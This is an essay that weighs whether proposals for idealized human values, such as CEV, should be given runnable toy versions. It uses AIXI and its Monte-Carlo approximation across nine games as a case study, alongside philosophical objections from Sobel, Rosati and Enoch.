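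But Shannon's method works unchanged for noughts and crosses, which has at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 sequences of moves, so he could easily have met a demand for a small working version. If size is the only obstacle to running a definition, it will often run in a smaller world. If nobody can find such a world, the definition may be incomplete. Nobody knows how to write CEV's rule for "had grown up farther together" even for a village of three people, so more computing power alone would not make CEV runnable.

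The reply is weaker against philosophers than against people who want to program a machine. A philosopher who says that a person's good is whatever they would want with full information is making a claim about what goodness is, and that claim could be true even if nobody could ever work out what any particular person would want.

### The hard part may be the part left out

Another argument against requiring a runnable version is that people build toy versions out of the parts of a problem they understand. They leave out first the parts they don't understand, which are usually why the problem is hard. Fred's desires, for instance, took only two passes to correct because the example gave him nothing to think about.

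*Unbounded analysis* contains a clearer case. Suppose we want to know how an AI could design a successor and justifiably trust it to keep the same goals. One apparent solution is for the AI to simulate the successor exactly and check everything it will do. But an AI can exactly simulate only a smaller AI, so each successor would have to be smaller than the last. The solution also avoids the actual difficulty, which is how to trust something without predicting its every action. Yudkowsky suggests that a paper being too easy to write is a warning sign of this mistake.

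This example counts against bad simplification rather than against runnable versions. The AI that simulates its successor was a proposal for an unlimited computer, and it left out the hard part even though it involved no code. Yudkowsky also describes a mistake that is easier to make on paper than in code. An author writes a formula for everything that is well understood, then adds a term for "all other effects" without explaining how to calculate it, which a programmer would notice immediately.

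His remedy works for both kinds of toy. When a solution seems too easy, its critics should say exactly what it left out and make that a requirement for the next attempt. Here, the new requirement was that the AI be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

### Easy schemes would have an advantage

If reviewers and funders rewarded proposals for being runnable, researchers would work on proposals that are easy to run. A scheme that tries to work out what people would want after forty years of reflection may take decades to program, while a majority vote on their present opinions takes an afternoon, but the slower scheme might still be closer to the truth. This argument assumes only that researchers respond to incentives and that how easy an answer is to compute has little to do with whether it is right.

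The attempts so far fit this pattern. Researchers have given people more information, had them discuss their views, and made those views more consistent, because known methods exist for this. None of the main experiments with people tried to make participants "more the people we wished we were", which is the condition that matters most for Fred and Steve.

The best reply is that ease of computation matters for a goal that a machine will have to act on. A perfect definition is useless to an AI that can't make a good guess at what the definition implies. This is a reason to look for ways to estimate the answer, as the prime number theorem does for the number of primes below an enormous limit. It doesn't justify preferring the vote, because an exact answer to the wrong question may be worse than an estimate of the right answer. A fair comparison would be between toy models that address the same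 part of the problem.

### AIXI, from a definition to nine games

Ku compared MetaEthical.AI to AIXI, whose history is a useful test of these arguments. Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a model of an ideal agent, in 2000 as a definition that no computer could run, and researchers later built a version that runs.

On each turn, an agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. It doesn't know the rules of its world, but it assumes that some program generates what it sees. AIXI chooses its actions as follows:

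1. Find every program that would have produced all the observations and rewards so far, given the actions taken.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^−(length in bits), so that simpler explanations count for more.
3. Use the weighted programs to calculate the total reward to expect from each possible action, looking a fixed number of turns ahead and assuming the best choices later.
4. Take the action with the highest expected total.

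Suppose only two programs fit the evidence. One is 10 bits long and puts gold worth 10 points behind the left door. The other is 12 bits long and puts a tiger worth −100 points there. The weights are 2^−10 and 2^−12, a ratio of four to one, so the gold has a probability of 80%. Opening the door is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 points. If the agent can listen for the tiger by giving up 1 point, it should listen first.

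No computer can complete step 1, for the same reason that none can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) therefore replaces the set of all programs with models that predict the next bit of experience from a limited number of recent bits, between 32 and 96 in the experiments. Its agent also samples possible futures, concentrating on the promising ones, instead of examining every one.

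The agent played nine games without being told the rules. With enough experience and computing time, it came close to the best possible play in eight of them. The table shows how much of each it needed in six of those eight.

| Game | Turns of experience | Seconds per move | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mouse looks for cheese in a maze | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| A tiger and gold are behind two doors | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
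| The same, but the agent must stand up first | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| Rock-paper-scissors with a predictable opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Noughts and crosses with a random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Three-card poker with an expert opponent | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the agent had to discover how to exploit an opponent that plays at random, except that it always plays rock again after winning with rock. The best strategy is to play scissors, which breaks even on average, until the opponent wins with rock, and then to play paper for a certain win. This strategy gives a certain win on one turn in four, so the best possible average score is 0.25, which the agent achieved. A version with a cruder search method averaged 0.20.

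The ninth game was a version of Pacman in which the player knows only a little about nearby walls, food and ghosts. It has about 10^60 possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. It sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts nearby.

### What the games revealed about the definition

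Veness and colleagues wanted to know whether the theory of AIXI could guide the design of a practical agent. The games are good evidence that it can, especially since the agent did at least as well as two rival learning programs in every comparison. They are much weaker evidence about whether AIXI is the right definition of an ideal agent, because if the agent had failed, a defender of the definition could have blamed the two substitutions. Veness and colleagues themselves expected the agent to do badly with real images or sound, where a short stretch of recent bits is not enough to predict what comes next.

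In theory, AIXI explores whenever it expects the information to be worth the reward it gives up. The practical agent could not look far enough ahead to do this reliably, so Veness and colleagues made it take random actions while it was learning. In the cheese maze, the probability of a random action was 0.999 × 0.9999^t on turn t. After 2,500 turns, the agent had learned enough to play almost perfectly, but this probability was still 78%.

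Veness and colleagues explained the random actions as a concession to limited computing power. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI can explore too little even with unlimited computing power. AIXI's weights depend on program length, which depends on the programming language. For a system that only makes predictions, the choice of language has a limited effect on the number of errors. Leike and Hutter showed that this limit does not hold for an agent that acts.

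Their proof constructs a language in which AIXI is nearly certain that departing from some arbitrary routine leads to "hell", where the reward is zero forever. As long as the agent follows the routine, hell looks exactly like the ordinary world, so the agent never finds out that it is wrong. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the agent gives hell a probability of 91%, leaving the routine is worth at most 0.09 × 1 = 0.09 to it, however good the alternatives are. The agent will therefore stick to any routine that yields a reward of more than 0.1.

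*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable world. The conjecture was false, and Leike and Hutter concluded that their results undermine every existing proof of AIXI's optimality. They mention extra exploration as one remedy. The agent in the nine games already had extra exploration for a different reason, so its success could easily have hidden the flaw. When a toy version needs an extra rule to work, it can be hard to tell whether the rule compensates for limited computing power or for a flaw in the definition.

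The games also shared one of AIXI's assumptions, that the agent is separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. A real AI would be part of the world, and its surroundings could damage or alter it. The ghosts in Pacman cannot affect the computer that chooses Pacman's moves, so more games of this kind would never have revealed the problem.

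Wyeth and Hutter instead used theorems to study the simplest way to make AIXI part of its world, which is to have it predict its own actions by the same rules as everything else. Researchers had usually assumed without proof that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some sequences of actions, the agent never reliably learns even a world where the reward copies its last action. But they proved that after a standard mathematical adjustment, it can learn any deterministic world. They don't know whether the unadjusted agent would ever choose the troublesome sequences itself.

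Researchers tested AIXI's feasibility by running a version of it, but they found the faults in its definition through proofs. This won't hold for every proposal, because AIXI's definition is short enough for mathematicians to prove things about it. Nobody could do the same for a process that involves a thousand citizens or a large language model.

### Idealized values have no score

The analogy with AIXI does not extend to judging the results. Every game returned a reward on every turn, so Veness and colleagues could compare agents by their average reward. In the poker game, they even knew that the best possible average was 1/18. Idealized values have no agreed measure of success, so if two toy versions of CEV recommended different things, researchers would have no comparable score for deciding which had done better.

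Programmers may still be able to check some of a toy version's answers. Arbital says that if an extrapolation finds no coherent sense in which people want to avoid being destroyed by a paperclip-making machine, its designers have probably set it up badly. Similarly, any scheme for helping people shouldn't hand them juice they don't know is poisoned. A programmer could collect hundreds of cases like these and reject any toy version that got them wrong.

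Such tests are worth having, but they cover only questions on which people already agree. We idealize because some present opinions are mistaken, and where people agree on a mistaken opinion, the test would penalize the right answer. A list of obvious cases written in America in 1800 would probably have treated a ban on interracial marriage as obviously right.

Passing a test is also less reassuring after many failed attempts. Arbital warns against a project that takes a dozen tries at defining CEV, because the version that finally passes would probably be the first one "all of whose remaining flaws were hidden". Suppose a test passes every sound design and catches 90% of flawed ones. If half of a team's designs are sound, a design that passes has a 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) = 91% chance of being sound. If only 1% are sound, the chance is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.099) = 9%. A long series of failures suggests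 that few of the team's designs are sound, so one that eventually passes is probably still flawed.

This argument applies to the final design, where a hidden flaw could be disastrous. It doesn't apply to early toy versions, provided that people use failures to understand the problem instead of adjusting the design until it passes. That may be difficult in practice, because a team under pressure can easily mistake an adjustment for an insight.

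Running a scheme can also make it harder for people to agree on it. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program his preferred figure into an AI, but both might accept an AI that works out the mass from evidence. This is easier to accept before the AI has answered. Similarly, people with different values might agree to follow everyone's extrapolated wishes as long as nobody knows whose present views will do best. A toy version that gave verdicts on abortion or eating meat would give each side a reason to judge the procedure by whether the verdict favored them. The designers could avoid some of this by testing on invented people or on questions that nobody cares about.

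### Faults that remain when the program works

Some objections to idealized-value proposals concern what the words in the definition mean. A program can run perfectly while leaving them untouched.

In 1994, before he defended idealizing, Sobel argued against theories that define a person's good as what they would want with full information. To compare two ways of life fairly, the informed person must know what each is like from the inside. But what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community depends partly on not knowing the alternatives, so no one can have that experience while knowing city life well. The person might live each life without remembering the others and then recover all the memories at once, but it is far from clear that anyone could hold all those memories together or judge them reliably.

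The philosopher Connie Rosati added in 1995 that different lives produce different people. A person's character affects what they notice and care about, so a soldier and a monk would judge the same experience differently. Someone who had lived both lives might have no single point of view from which to compare them. Or they might have a new point of view, so foreign to the person they started as that this earlier person would have little reason to take their advice.

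A programmer could easily write a toy version of the theory that Sobel and Rosati criticize. It might set two variables to true, "knows what life in the community is like" and "knows what city life is like", and choose the life with the higher score. The program would run, stop and give the same answer every time, with no sign in its output of the problems they raise. Sobel objects that no real person could be in the state that the two variables describe, and Rosati objects that the scores would change while the person learned.

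A simulation can help explore the objection once a philosopher has raised it. A programmer who had read Rosati could let each life change the weights the person uses to judge the next, and see how often the order of the lives changes the verdict. But the programmer would have got that idea from Rosati, not from the first program.

Neither objection rules out more modest idealization. Fred needs only to learn which box holds the diamond, which he can do without living anyone else's life. The citizens in a deliberative poll remain recognisably themselves. The objections matter more as a scheme requires more knowledge and more change in a person, so a small toy version is likely to look safer than the full scheme would be.

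A run is even less able to settle Enoch's question of why anyone who grounds value in desires should idealize them. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, his rejoinder to Sobel, takes up that question again. Suppose one program gives people more information and another makes them more obedient. Both can run, converge and produce consistent wishes. We would call only the first an improvement, but we would know that before running either.

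Some philosophers answer Enoch by comparing value to colour. Even if being red is a matter of how things look to people, it makes sense to go by how they look in normal light rather than in a dark nightclub. This may explain why some conditions count for more than others. The comparison works less well for values, because people mostly agree about what normal light is but not about what normal reflection is.

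Mayo-Wilson and Zollman draw a similar line, though they are enthusiastic about simulation. They list six uses of thought experiments and argue that simulations can do better at five of them, such as working out what would happen in an imaginary society or showing that something is possible. The exception is drawing out people's moral intuitions. Kant, for example, imagined a world in which everyone breaks promises when convenient, and concluded that nobody would believe promises. A simulation could test that conclusion, but not whether such a world would be bad.

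### Proofs and repairs as signs of progress

If people ask for a toy version because they want evidence of progress, other kinds of evidence should count too. An impossibility proof can cover cases of every size, while a run covers only the cases somebody tried. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof about irrational agents may have saved other researchers years of trying to work out people's values from behaviour alone. Leike and Hutter's results were all negative, but people learned more about AIXI as a definition from them than from the nine games.

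A proof is limited by its premises. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that a machine can observe only a person's behavior, so their result does not apply directly to a machine that can also examine the person's brain. Running a definition also involves hidden premises, but a run that goes wrong can sometimes expose them.

Resolving an ambiguity is a more modest kind of progress. Short examples on paper were enough to show that Ku's account of preferences had to cover gambles and that Bostrom's parliament should not start from a random dictator. Such repairs are harder to count than successful runs, and authors may overestimate how much they have clarified. A fair test is whether the repair lets a critic derive a consequence that the author has to accept.

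### Demands that survive

A definition can deserve to be taken seriously before its author has run it. Requiring a run first, which is the strongest form of the demand, would have excluded AIXI for nine years and would reward a quick vote over a serious attempt at a harder problem. The person who proposes an ideal also need not be the one who programs it. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman recommend a division of labour in which some philosophers write simulations and others don't.

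It is still reasonable to demand precision, at least from proposals meant to guide a machine. The author should write down the steps in enough detail for a programmer to see which ones are missing, and should say when a step only names something that nobody understands. If the definition is too large to run, the author should also try to describe a smaller world in which it would run, as Shannon's method would in noughts and crosses. A philosophical account of what makes a life good need not meet these requirements unless somebody proposes to build it.

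A claim about how a procedure behaves, such as that it will stop, that people will agree, or that the order of the steps doesn't matter, should come with its own proof or run. When nobody can find a proof, as with most schemes that involve real people or language models, a run may be the only option. A failed run is most informative when the toy version made success easier than it would be in reality, as Baumgaertner and Lassiter tried to make it for their agents. If the run succeeds, it is most informative when the toy version kept the part that people expected to fail.

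The case for requiring a runnable version is strongest when somebody intends to give an AI real power on the basis of a definition. The designers can't then justify omitting it by saying the definition was only meant to describe success, because the AI will have to act on some approximation of that definition. They would be reckless not to test the approximation on small cases first, including some that the definition's critics chose. Passing those tests would not answer the objections of Sobel, Rosati or Enoch, so the designers would also owe people an argument for why anyone should follow the result.
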